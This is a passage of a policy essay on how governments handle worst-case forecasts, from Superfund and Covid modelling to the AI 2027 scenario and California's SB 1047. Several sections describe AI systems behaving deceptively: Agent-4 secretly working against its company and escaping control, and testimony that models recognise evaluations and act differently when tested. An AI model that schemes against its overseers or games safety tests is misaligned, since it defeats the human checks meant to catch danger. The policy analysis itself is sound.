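Neither version still binds American agencies. The council's power to issue binding rules came from an order by President Carter, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2025) then deleted all the council's regulations under the Act, effective that April. The council's rule of the same title (2026) made the deletion final, after about 108,000 comments, some 90,000 of them form letters.

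The Act still applies, but each agency now writes its own procedures. The Department of the Interior (2026) keeps most of its procedures in a handbook outside the federal code. The Council on Environmental Quality's optional *Agency NEPA Procedures Template* suggests that agencies assessing whether effects are significant do new research only if it is essential to evaluating the alternatives and not unreasonably slow or expensive.

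Nuclear regulators now assess severe accidents by multiplying harm by probability. In a case before the D.C. Circuit (2026), two environmental groups challenged the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's finding that the impacts of severe accidents at ageing reactors are "small". The commission accepted that an accident could have significant consequences, but judged it so unlikely that the "probability-weighted consequences" were low.

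Weighting consequences by probability leaves out how severe an accident would be. An accident that would kill 10,000 people and has a 1 in 10 million chance of happening in a given year has a weighted consequence of a thousandth of a death a year, the same as a minor hazard that kills one person every thousand years. An official who minimises expected loss should treat the two alike, but one who gives extra weight to the worst case would want to know how many people each could kill.

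### Caution hidden in the inputs

Officials can also base a decision on a worst case without anyone calling it one. To estimate the cancer risk from a waste site, an analyst multiplies several uncertain quantities, such as the concentration of a chemical in the soil, the amount of soil a child swallows and the chemical's potency. For each, the analyst may choose a figure that is probably too high, to be safe.

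In *The Perils of Prudence* (1986), the economists Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser argued that these cautious choices compound. If an analyst estimates a risk by multiplying five quantities and triples each one, the estimate is 243 times as high. The same happens with probabilities. If an analyst multiplies three independent quantities, each following a bell curve of the same width on a logarithmic scale, and sets each at a level it has only a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding, the true risk has only about a 1 in 450 chance of exceeding the estimate.

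Overstating every risk equally would at least leave their order unchanged. But analysts exaggerate most where they know least, so cautious estimates can direct money to the wrong places. Imagine that an agency can afford to clean up one of two sites:

| Site | Best estimate of cancers prevented | Cautious estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Well-studied site | 10 | 20 |
| Poorly studied site | 1 | 50 |

The agency chooses the poorly studied site because its cautious estimate is higher, and nine more people are expected to get cancer as a result. Nichols and Zeckhauser wanted analysts to report unbiased estimates and leave caution to the officials who make the decision.

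Kip Viscusi, whose 1997 experiment found that laypeople overweight high estimates, later studied officials' decisions with James Hamilton. In *Are Risk Regulators Rational?* (1999), they examined clean-up decisions at 130 sites in Superfund, the federal programme for the worst toxic waste sites. They found that political influence and familiar biases in judging risk helped to explain how strictly the Environmental Protection Agency cleaned up a site. For instance, the agency tended to set stricter targets where residents were more likely to vote.

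In a companion study of 150 sites, *How Costly Is "Clean"?* (1999), Hamilton and Viscusi estimated that most clean-ups would each prevent less than a tenth of a cancer case and cost more than $100 million per case prevented. That is over ten times today's value of a statistical life. They also calculated that the most effective 5% of the spending achieved more than 99% of the reduction in cancer.

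Much of this waste came from the agency's focus on the risk to a single highly exposed person, such as someone expected to build a house on the site in future. A 1 in 1,000 risk to a family of four means 0.004 expected cases, while a 1 in 100,000 risk to 100,000 people means one. An official who considers only individual risk would see the second risk as a hundred times smaller.

Clean-ups have benefits besides preventing cancer, such as protecting groundwater and preventing other illnesses, so the cost per cancer case overstates the waste. The study is also observational, and the researchers could not vary the risk estimates to see how officials would respond. Still, it is the closest evidence here of what worst-case assumptions cost in practice. Nothing suggests that the officials saw the cost per cancer case when they made their decisions.

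### Report 9 and the first British lockdown

On 16 March 2020, the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson and his colleagues at Imperial College London published Report 9, which projected about 510,000 deaths from Covid-19 in Great Britain if nobody acted to slow its spread. In the model, roughly four-fifths of the population caught the virus and about 0.9% of those infected died. The figure left out extra deaths caused by overwhelmed hospitals.

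This was a worst case only in assuming that neither the government nor the public would react, which the modellers themselves called unlikely. For the virus itself, they used their central assumptions. They still projected about 250,000 deaths under a milder policy of isolating the sick and protecting the old. They concluded that the government would have to suppress the epidemic, possibly until a vaccine was available, but said they had not considered the economic or ethical implications.

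Boris Johnson, the prime minister, announced a lockdown a week after Report 9 came out. Other advice and events in Italy had also pushed the government towards a lockdown, so we can't attribute the decision to the report alone.

Alongside the projection, officials could have roughly estimated the economic value of preventing deaths. Suppose that restrictions prevented 400,000 deaths. At £2 million each, about what British transport officials pay to prevent a death, the benefit would be £800 billion, more than a third of a year's national output. But most of the dead would have been old. If each had lost ten healthy years, and the government valued a year at £60,000, the benefit would be £240 billion, or 11% of national output. The economy shrank by about 10% in 2020, although it would have shrunk without a lockdown too, because frightened people stay at home.

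The two methods of valuing a life differ here by a factor of more than three, so the choice between them could determine whether a long lockdown is worthwhile. Jones's comparison with American spending on Covid depends on the same choice.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's report on political decision-making, published in November 2025, describes how advice reached ministers. They received epidemiological modelling through the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which did not advise on economics. The Treasury supplied economic advice separately, so ministers and their staff had to combine the two themselves, under great pressure.

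The inquiry concluded that the government had done "too little, too late". It rejected the criticism that the lockdown was wrong, but thought that earlier action might have made it unnecessary. It also cited a modelled estimate that locking down a week sooner would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England in the first wave. Like Report 9's figure, this estimate describes a scenario that never happened.

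### The Omicron decision

In December 2021, British ministers faced another set of severe projections and responded differently. Cases of the Omicron variant were doubling every two or three days. England had already introduced "Plan B", which included masks, Covid passes and working from home. Modellers at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine projected between 24,700 and 74,800 deaths in England by the end of April without tighter restrictions. SAGE reported scenarios in which daily deaths peaked at between 600 and 6,000.

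The cabinet met on 20 December and decided against further restrictions in England. Hospital admissions there peaked at a little over 2,000 a day, and deaths at fewer than 300. Total deaths over the five months were close to the bottom of the London School's range.

The gap arose mainly because the London School's scenarios assumed that Omicron was about as dangerous to an infected person as the previous variant, and it turned out to be much milder. Early reports from South Africa had already suggested this. Graham Medley, who chaired the government's modelling group, told the journalist Fraser Nelson that the group generally modelled what officials asked for, and that officials were mostly interested in situations that would require a decision. Scenarios that require no action are of little use for planning hospital beds, but a minister who sees only scenarios that require action may not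 realise that others were left out.

It is hard to say whether the ministers judged well or were lucky. Waiting had some value because it let ministers decide with more evidence, and British studies published two days after the cabinet met confirmed that Omicron patients were less likely to need hospital treatment. Waiting was also risky, because if infections double every three days, there are five times as many after a week. The inquiry noted that the consequences would have been disastrous if Omicron had been as severe as earlier variants, or the vaccines less effective.

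### Why an averted projection is hard to score

Report 9 projected 510,000 deaths if the country took no action, so the actual number of deaths cannot show whether the projection was accurate. More than 230,000 people in the United Kingdom had died with Covid by the end of 2023, after several lockdowns and a vaccination campaign. Critics can call the projection alarmist because fewer people died, while defenders can reply that fewer died because the government acted on it.

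Parts of the projection can still be tested. Later studies of infections and deaths supported its assumption of a fatality rate near 0.9% for Britain's first wave. However, people were already travelling less before the lockdown, contrary to the assumption that nobody would change their behaviour. Researchers can also compare countries with different restrictions, but those countries also differ in population age, housing and much else.

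The Omicron scenarios are easier to assess because England kept the policy they assumed. But many people cancelled Christmas plans and millions had booster jabs, so the outcome doesn't show exactly what would have happened if everyone had ignored the warnings. Scotland and Wales tightened their rules after Christmas, which gives researchers a rough comparison.

A forecast of AI catastrophe would be even harder to score than an epidemic forecast, because epidemiologists could at least measure the fatality rate while the argument went on. If governments paused AI development and no catastrophe followed, supporters would credit the pause and opponents would say there had never been any danger.

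### One scenario for each risk

British emergency planners limit how bad a worst case may be by leaving out the extremely unlikely. For each entry in the National Risk Register, the public version of a classified assessment, they describe a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is severe but plausible. They then score its likelihood and impact, each from 1 to 5.

In the 2023 edition's pandemic scenario, half the population falls ill and up to 840,000 people die. Planners gave this a 5% to 25% chance within five years. That estimate applies only to this scenario, and a reader who misses this could easily think the combined chance of all milder pandemics is at most 25%.

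A single scenario can also mislead the planners. Before Covid, they had one scenario for pandemic influenza, with hundreds of thousands of deaths, and another for a new infectious disease, with up to 100 deaths. Covid was a new infectious disease that killed on the scale of the influenza scenario. The Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, in 2024, recommended that governments stop relying on single reasonable worst-case scenarios and assess a wider range for each risk. It also criticised planners for concentrating on coping with a disaster and giving too little thought to preventing it.

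The 2023 register classed AI as a chronic risk, meaning a continuing problem rather than a sudden emergency, so AI had no worst-case scenario of its own and no scores. The register gave misinformation and lost economic competitiveness as examples of possible harm.

The scoring would not suit AI forecasts very well. The highest impact score covers any event with more than 1,000 deaths, so a serious industrial accident and human extinction could both score 5. The lowest likelihood score covers everything below 0.2%, so a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction would score the same as a 1 in a billion chance. These scales are adequate for deciding how many ambulances to buy, but not for deciding whether a pause on AI is worth its cost.

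### American guidance for unknown probabilities

Circular A-4, from the White House Office of Management and Budget, tells American agencies how to compare the costs and benefits of a proposed rule. The office issued it in 2003 and replaced it in 2023. In January 2025, President Trump ordered the office to revoke the 2023 version and reinstate the 2003 one.

The 2003 text requires a formal analysis of probabilities for rules with economic effects of more than $1 billion a year. When scientists disagree too much for this, an agency may present several plausible scenarios without giving each a probability, along with any information that helps to show which is most likely. The agency should also consider whether to do more research before issuing the rule.

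When an agency can't quantify an important benefit, the circular recommends a break-even analysis. The Department of Homeland Security has used this method for rules against terrorism, since nobody knows how likely an attack is. If a security rule costs $500 million a year and an attack would do $10 billion of damage, the rule breaks even if it prevents one attack every 20 years.

A department writing rules for an AI pause could follow the same procedure. It would estimate the cost of the pause, describe several outcomes and calculate how far the pause would have to lower the chance of catastrophe to justify that cost. It could not show ministers or legislators a worst case by itself. But Circular A-4 has no formula for deciding whether to act if credible estimates fall on both sides of the break-even point, so how much weight to give the worst case would remain a political decision. The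 circular applies to agencies but not to Congress, which can vote for a pause without any analysis.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

All these officials had data of a kind that forecasters of AI extinction lack. Tankers had spilled oil before, and toxicologists could give animals known doses of a chemical. Influenza pandemics had killed millions in the previous century, and doctors could count Omicron patients within weeks.

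The 1986 test would therefore be awkward to apply to AI. An agency could include cyberattacks by AI systems, because some have already happened. But experts dispute whether the risk of extinction is supported by "credible scientific evidence" or is "pure conjecture." The duty to report responsible opposing views might lead the agency to include the extinction forecast, but critics of the forecast would probably challenge that in court.

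The possible mistakes with AI are also much larger than those the Superfund officials and the British cabinet had to choose between. An agency that cleans up a waste site unnecessarily loses some tens of millions of dollars, and it can spend less on the next one. An unnecessary ten-year pause on AI could delay cures for millions of people, and an unrestricted system that escaped control could leave nobody alive to correct the mistake.

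## The AI 2027 scenario and the problem of one dominant forecast

For some weeks in 2020, Report 9 was the main forecast people in British politics argued about. Perhaps the nearest equivalent for AI is *AI 2027*, a story by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) in which a fictional American company builds AI that outperforms people at every mental task by December 2027. They published it in April 2025, and within seven weeks the US vice president said he had read it. Critics have since complained that it crowded other forecasts out of American policy.

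### What the scenario forecasts

In the AI 2027 scenario, a company called OpenBrain uses each of its AI systems to help build the next. A system that can replace the best human programmers arrives in March 2027. By autumn, OpenBrain's staff find circumstantial evidence that their newest system, Agent-4, is secretly working against them. A committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4 while a Chinese rival is only two months behind.

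AI 2027 has two endings. In the "race" ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4, and the AI eventually kills almost everybody. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee shuts Agent-4 down and switches to systems that people can monitor. Humanity survives, though a few people end up with enormous power.

AI 2027 includes separate forecasts of timing, computing power and AI goals. It also draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. It describes its scenario as "one of many possible futures" and says the forecast is much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than afterwards. From 2027, it says, progress could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster.

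The year in AI 2027's title was its authors' mode, the single most likely year, and their medians were somewhat later. The two can differ a lot. A forecaster who gives an event a 20% chance of happening in 2027, 15% each in 2028 and 2029, and 50% in all later years together has a mode of 2027 and a median at the end of 2029. She also thinks there is an 80% chance that the event won't happen in 2027. The scenario's foreword has included a note explaining this since November 2025, seven months after publication.

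Adding detail to a story makes it less likely. If each of a story's ten steps has an 80% chance, given the steps before it, the whole story has about an 11% chance. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland accepts this trade-off because he thinks specific hypotheses are useful even when a particular one is unlikely. Readers may not lower their estimate of a story's probability to account for its detail. In a 1982 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about a break in relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. The forecasters gave a higher probability to a break following a Russian invasion of Poland than to a break for any reason.

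### How it reached officials

A newspaper column, reprinted in The Star as *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), introduced the scenario in its first week, and Kokotajlo discussed it on several popular podcasts. Ross Douthat of the New York Times, one of his interviewers, soon afterwards interviewed Vice President JD Vance in Rome, in an episode dated 21 May by Metacast's *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies* (2025).

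Vance told Douthat that he worried about AI and had read Kokotajlo's paper. Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. "I don't know," Vance said. He wondered whether China would pause too, and whether Americans would end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." if it didn't. The interview shows that the scenario reached a very senior official and that he didn't dismiss a pause, but not that it changed any of his decisions.

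The evidence that AI 2027 influenced Congress is weaker. At a June 2025 hearing on AI held by the House committee on competition with China, lawmakers showed an awareness of advanced AI that, according to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, would have been unthinkable months earlier. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that matches people at most mental work.) Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi announced a bill requiring AGI to be aligned with human values. But the "nightmare scenario" he showed his colleagues was a clip from the film *The Matrix*, according to the transcript (U.S. Congress, 2025). Politicians already knew plenty of stories about rogue machines before AI 2027 was published in April 2025, so a speech about one is poor evidence that the speaker had read the scenario.

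Kokotajlo (2026) reached lawmakers more directly on 30 September 2026, when he told a Senate subcommittee in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* that companies could automate AI research "any year now". He put the chance of this happening by the end of 2028 at about 50%.

### The charge that it crowded out other views

The complaint peaked in late 2025, after Kokotajlo said that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Marcus claimed that the United States had built its entire national policy around an idea that lacked sound analysis. He believed that the White House relied on a handful of podcasts, whose hosts had promoted the scenario and refused to let him reply. He also reported that Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, was angry at having been "sold a bill of goods".

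Marcus speaks from experience as one of the dissenters who say nobody would hear them, so his account of the podcasts is some evidence that their audiences heard one side. Inferring that the scenario changed national policy is a much larger leap. In February 2025, two months before the scenario appeared, Vance told a summit in Paris that "excessive regulation" could cripple the AI industry, as Fortune (2025) reported. American officials had also worried about losing technological races to China for a decade or more. The scenario came too late to cause these views, although it may have strengthened them.

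If the administration based its policy on *AI 2027*, it ignored the part of the story in which racing ends in extinction, because it chose to race. Still, both sides can find support in the text. OpenBrain's safety team wants to stop Agent-4, and its managers answer that stopping alone would hand the lead to China, which is more or less what Vance said to Douthat. *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, a critique posted on LessWrong, argues that the thriller plot about China overwhelms the safety message and that the scenario failed to make officials take a pause seriously. Another reader disagreed and counted it a great success that a vice president had considered a pause at all, given how Washington usually talks about China.

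Both readings fit the interview. Someone who already wants to beat China can accept the scenario's dates, conclude that the prize is close and race harder, while someone who already fears AI can accept them and demand a pause. At the June hearing, Beall (2025) tried to separate these views, telling the committee that the United States was in both a familiar race for commercial and military advantage and an unprecedented one towards superintelligence. A forecast of when powerful AI will arrive doesn't determine which race an official should care about.

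Later events also make it hard to believe that one forecast had dominated thinking in Washington. In September 2026 the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a warning about extinction, and dozens of lawmakers responded with proposals. "This is the first time most politicians have actually heard from a researcher," a policy adviser said in Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. If the adviser was even roughly right, most of Congress had paid little attention to *AI 2027* in the preceding 17 months. President Trump said he had no concerns about extinction and worried about not winning, according to The Indian Express' *US lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn of extinction*.

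### The moving dates

Kokotajlo and Lifland have published their forecasts for years, so anyone can follow the revisions. The medians below are for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. They come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) and, for the last row, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

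| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Newspapers reported the later dates as a climbdown. A typical headline was the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. The AI Futures Project replied that some reporters had compared its old mode with its new median, which exaggerates the change, and that others had mistaken Lifland's figures for Kokotajlo's. The forecasters admitted that they had not displayed their old medians prominently.

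Then, in April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast from late 2029 up to mid-2028 for an "automated coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers. New models were doing longer programming tasks than he had expected, and he lowered his estimate of the length of task an automated coder would have to handle. Marcus had written that even Kokotajlo now doubted AGI would come this decade, but that was out of date within about five months.

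Suppose a government had scheduled an AI licensing law to take effect two years before Kokotajlo's median. In April 2025, it would have aimed for mid-2026. It would have postponed the law to December 2028 in January 2026, then brought it forward to mid-2027 in April 2026. Companies could hardly plan for such a law, and each revision would give its opponents an excuse to call the danger a false alarm.

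The implied chance of AGI arriving soon changed much less than those dates did. If we assume, for simplicity, that AGI has the same chance of arriving each year until it does, Kokotajlo's three medians imply chances of roughly 47%, 35% and 48% that it arrives within three years of each forecast. A government that thought preparation worthwhile at any chance above 10% would have kept preparing throughout.

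Even the probabilities depend on uncertain inputs. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, a research nonprofit that measures AI abilities, found that changing one of the 33 parameters in the AI Futures Project's model could move the forecast arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. That parameter controls whether each doubling in the length of tasks AI can do is easier than the last, and experts disagree on whether it is. A note from the AI Futures Project attributes much of the gap between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts to "a pure vibes-level difference".

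### Checking the story against events

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), a review of its own scenario, found that AI was progressing at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. But the best score on a popular programming benchmark rose from 72% to only 74.5% by mid-2025, rather than the predicted 85%.

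In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. Some of the increase may have come from a change in method, because the group dropped its old predictions about mid-2025 benchmarks, including the one that had been badly wrong. It graded the "China Wakes Up" episode as a miss because Beijing does not appear to have merged its AI projects. It named its forecast of public concern about AI as its biggest error.

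A 70% pace is impressive for a forecast of this kind and a reason to take the authors' views on programming seriously. But the accuracy of a forecast about AI's abilities is little evidence of whether a system would escape control, as Agent-4 does in the race ending.

The August update also clarified what the dates mean. From then on, the group's forecasts assumed that AI develops as fast as technically possible, with no government slowing it down. Earlier forecasts had been unclear about this. Some forecasters had explicitly made that assumption, but others may not have. Officials therefore can't treat the new dates as a prediction of what will happen, and comparing them with the older dates is risky.

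### How one forecast displaces others

A vivid story like that of Agent-4 is easier to remember and retell than the quartiles of an expert survey. Repetition can also make an opinion seem widespread. In experiments published in 2007, the psychologist Kimberlee Weaver and colleagues found that hearing one group member express an opinion three times had almost as much of this effect as hearing it from three different members.

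Officials may also hear the same forecast from several connected sources. CSET's *Testimony Before the U.S. House Committee on the Judiciary*, given to a subcommittee, quotes the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind on how soon AGI will come. *AI 2027* opens with predictions by the heads of the same three companies, and both documents quote the same phrase from Sam Altman about superintelligence. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, examined an earlier claim of "AGI by 2027" by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had also worked at OpenAI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyzes a survey meant partly to track the "AI 2027 worldview", and was a joint project with the scenario's publisher and AI Digest, which Lifland co-founded. None of this is improper, but these documents don't independently confirm one another.

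Overlap matters because forecasts that share sources also share mistakes. If n forecasts are equally uncertain and the errors of any two have a correlation of r, averaging them is as good as averaging this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Five forecasts with a correlation of 0.8 are therefore worth about 1.2 independent forecasts.

Forecasters add to the correlation when they follow one another, which economists call herding. The evidence on herding is mixed. Harrison Hong, Jeffrey Kubik and Amit Solomon found in 2000 that young stock analysts were more likely than older ones to lose their jobs after bold forecasts, and stayed closer to the consensus. But David Laster and colleagues showed in 1999 that economic forecasters who profit from publicity tend to move away from the consensus, because they gain more from being right when few others are. AI forecasters with newsletters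 could have either motive.

The AI 2027 forecasters influence one another. In 2024, Lifland moved his AGI forecast from 2038 to 2035, partly, he says, because he had spent time with people who expected AGI sooner. Kokotajlo chose a slower rate of progress for his August 2026 forecast partly out of respect for Lifland and another researcher. This is sensible, since other people's judgement is evidence, but it means their agreement counts for less. The scenario's title also obscures some disagreement. The forecasting company FutureSearch (2025), a co-author of the scenario's timelines forecast, had predicted that superhuman programmers would take about three times as long to arrive as its partners thought.

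Politicians, meanwhile, want a numerical estimate of the risk. Senator Ted Cruz recalled asking Elon Musk on a podcast for the odds that AI destroys humanity, and Musk guessed "10-20%". According to International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* (2026), Cruz repeated the figure on television a year later as a reason for alarm.

Since 2011 the economist Charles Manski has written about "incredible certitude", the habit of giving policymakers exact predictions that rest on assumptions too weak to support them. His standard example is the Congressional Budget Office, which gives a single figure for how a bill will change the deficit over ten years. It predicted that the health-care legislation of 2010 would reduce the deficit by $138 billion, and gave no range. Manski thinks analysts do this because they believe officials won't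 accept anything else. He likes to repeat a story that President Johnson supposedly said "ranges are for cattle" to an economist who had offered him a range.

Manski also formulated a "law of decreasing credibility", under which conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them get stronger. A scenario that dates events to the month requires very strong assumptions. *AI 2027* mostly escapes his criticism because it states its uncertainties along with its dates. Headline writers left out the uncertainties, though the year in the title made that easier.

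### What would show displacement

Researchers could test the charge by collecting the transcripts of every congressional hearing on AI from, say, 2023 to 2026 and recording each forecast that a witness or member cites, with its author, its date and whether the speaker mentioned its uncertainty. Suppose speakers cited other forecasts 20 times in the year before *AI 2027*, and in the year after cited *AI 2027* 30 times and the others still 20 times. The others' share would have fallen from 100% to 40%, even though speakers cited them as often as before. If citations of the other forecasts had instead fallen to eight, displacement would be a better explanation.

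Transcripts don't show what officials read in private, so researchers would also want briefing notes, lists of whom officials met, and guest lists from closed events. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, names Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra as invited speakers. All three are known for taking the danger very seriously, and none is known for expecting slow progress. But this was one senator's briefing on dangers, so it is hardly a fair sample of what officials hear.

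Nobody appears to have published such a count. Without one, Marcus's charge plausibly describes some podcasts but remains unproven for American policy. The scattered evidence from Congress suggests a looser kind of dominance, in which a small circle of people at or near a few companies supplies most of the alarming forecasts, and *AI 2027* is one of several.

### Several futures instead of one

One remedy is to give officials several scenarios so that they don't treat any single one as the expected future. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, published five in 2025, ranging from a plateau in AI progress to a rapid take-off. A Canadian workshop worked through several national security scenarios. The British Government Office for Science published five scenarios for 2030 before the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, including one in which AI falls short of expectations.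 There is little public evidence that any of these sets changed a decision, and nobody has tested whether readers remember all the scenarios in a set or only the most frightening one.

Narayanan and Kapoor offered a rival forecast in *AI as Normal Technology*, published the same month as *AI 2027*. They argued that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because businesses and institutions adopt new methods slowly. They favour making society more resilient, for example with better cyber defences, over restricting who may build AI. Under their forecast, a long pause would sacrifice a lot to prevent something that wasn't going to happen, whereas resilience alone would come far too late if Kokotajlo is right. Late in 2025 the two camps published a joint list of points they agree on, including that alignment is unsolved and that transparency and auditing are worth having.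 An official can act on those points without choosing between the forecasts.

Robust decision making turns this kind of search into a procedure. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes set it out at the RAND Corporation in 2003 for decisions under deep uncertainty. It looks for policies that do tolerably well across many futures, instead of the best policy for the likeliest one:

1. Officials and analysts agree on the goals, the available policies, the main unknowns and a model connecting them.
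2. Analysts run every policy through hundreds or thousands of futures, without first deciding how likely each future is.
3. They look for what the failures of each policy have in common.
4. Officials compare what each policy gains and gives up, and ask how likely the conditions for failure would have to be to change their choice.
5. They redesign the promising policies to fix their weaknesses, and start again.

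American water managers used the method in a 2012 study of the Colorado River. Climate models give conflicting projections of the river's future flow. No government appears to have published a similar study of limits on AI.

A small example illustrates this, using invented losses in the same arbitrary units as before. AI that can automate its own development arrives either early, in 2028, or late, in 2035, and is either safe or dangerous. The government considers two possible pauses, one starting on a fixed date in 2028 and the other starting when tests show that AI can do most AI research alone.

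| Policy | Early, safe | Early, dangerous | Late, safe | Late, dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Pause on a fixed date | 400 | 450 | 100 | 1,100 |
| Pause triggered by tests | 420 | 500 | 420 | 500 |

If the government can tolerate a loss of up to 600, only the triggered pause is acceptable in all four futures. The fixed pause fails when AI arrives late, because it stops weak models in 2028 and ends long before dangerous ones appear. A government with a triggered pause could also ignore most revisions to Kokotajlo's dates.

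This robustness can raise the expected loss. If p is the chance that AI is dangerous, the expected loss is 1,000p with no limits and 420 + 80p with the triggered pause, so the pause is better on this measure only if p is above about 46%. At 10%, the government would expect to lose 428 with the pause, compared with 100 with no limits. The limit of 600 largely determined the result in the example, and choosing that limit means deciding how much weight to give the worst case. Officials still have to make that choice when they use robust decision making, though the method makes it explicit.

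The triggered pause has a weakness of the kind the third step is meant to find. If the tests miss the moment when AI becomes able to automate research, the pause never starts and the government still loses 1,000 in a dangerous world. Kokotajlo told the Senate that models increasingly recognise when they are being evaluated, and that their behaviour in tests will soon reveal almost nothing about how they behave elsewhere. A redesigned policy might therefore also use signs that are harder for a model to fake, such as how much of a company's research its own staff still do. Regulators would need much better access to the companies to check this.

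## California and European Union laws on catastrophic AI risk

In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill on catastrophic AI risk, which the governor vetoed. In 2025 it passed a milder one, which he signed. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, covers similar dangers. Readers can check the public record on each law to see which worst case its supporters described, whether they gave it a probability, who estimated the costs, and which alternatives anyone compared.

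### SB 1047

Senator Scott Wiener wrote the 2024 bill, SB 1047. Its final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models trained using more than 10²⁶ operations, at a computing cost above $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost above $10 million. Starting in 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute thresholds, but the dollar thresholds would only have risen with inflation.

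The worst case in the bill was a "critical harm", which meant any of the following:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- harm on the same scale from a model that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a crime if a person did it
- other harms of comparable severity.

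The bill would have required developers to write a safety protocol, be able to shut their models down, test each model before release and hire an outside auditor every year. It was a restriction because it would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could have sought a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30% for later violations. If that computing power cost $1 billion, the maximum fines would have been $100 million and $300 million, and a court could have added damages.

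The phrase "unreasonable risk" is the closest the bill came to a probability. American courts often judge whether somebody took reasonable care by comparing the burden of a precaution with the harm it would probably have prevented. Judge Learned Hand put this as a formula in 1947, under which omitting a precaution is careless if the precaution costs less than the reduction in the chance of harm multiplied by the size of the harm. If a safeguard costs $10 million and the harm would be $500 million, a developer should adopt it if it lowers the chance of harm by more than 2 percentage points, which is again a break-even probability. The legislature left the comparison to developers before a release and to courts after an accident.

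### What supporters and opponents claimed

Supporters of the bill warned of something much worse than $500 million in damage. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), a June analysis of the bill, opens with a letter in which current and former employees of AI companies warned that losing control of AI could result in human extinction. It also quotes the one-sentence statement, signed by the heads of the leading companies, that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The committee didn't estimate the probability of extinction, but it judged it "Possible, but unlikely" that ChatGPT's then-current model could cause a critical harm. The most advanced models of the time had used about a tenth of the threshold compute, so the bill was aimed at models that nobody was known to have built.

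Opponents disputed both the forecast and the cost. The trade group Chamber of Progress wrote that the bill concerned "nightmare scenarios for which there is no basis in reality". The main economic case against it was *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills* (2024), a short slide deck by the consultancy Encina Advisors, which concluded that the bill would cause substantial parts of California's AI industry to close or leave the state. The California Chamber of Commerce, which led the business coalition against the bill, publicised this conclusion in *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes* (2024).

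Encina Advisors didn't estimate how much of the industry California would lose, and conceded that the loss was difficult to quantify. Its figures cover what the state might lose, such as the $27.4 billion invested in Bay Area AI start-ups in 2023. It also cites $1.86 billion a year in state income tax from one industry category, but that category covers research in engineering and the physical and life sciences generally, so much of the money is unrelated to AI. The slides also wrongly describe a rise in capital gains tax revenue from $7.6 billion to $17.6 billion as 32%, when it is 132%.

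Even with a sound estimate of departures, a governor and a president should count the loss differently. If a company moves to Texas, California loses the tax revenue but the country keeps most of the output. Wiener also argued that moving would not exempt a company from the bill if it still did business in California.

State agencies estimated only what the bill would cost the state. A Senate analysis reproduced on CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) gives $5 million to $10 million a year for a new regulator and its board, about $7 million a year for a proposed public computing cluster called CalCompute, and perhaps a few million for the Department of Justice. If the total were $20 million a year, preventing one $500 million disaster every 25 years would have offset the cost to the state. But nobody in the legislature estimated what developers would spend on compliance or what people would lose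 if a useful model came out late.

The estimates also did not reflect later changes to the bill. Encina Advisors finished its slides ten days before the amendments of 22 August. These amendments removed the regulator but kept its board, replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with one to take "reasonable care", and dropped a certification under penalty of perjury. According to Fortune (2024), Anthropic told the governor that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its harms to the industry. This was one of the few direct comparisons of the bill's benefits and harms, and it came from a company the bill would have regulated.

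### The veto

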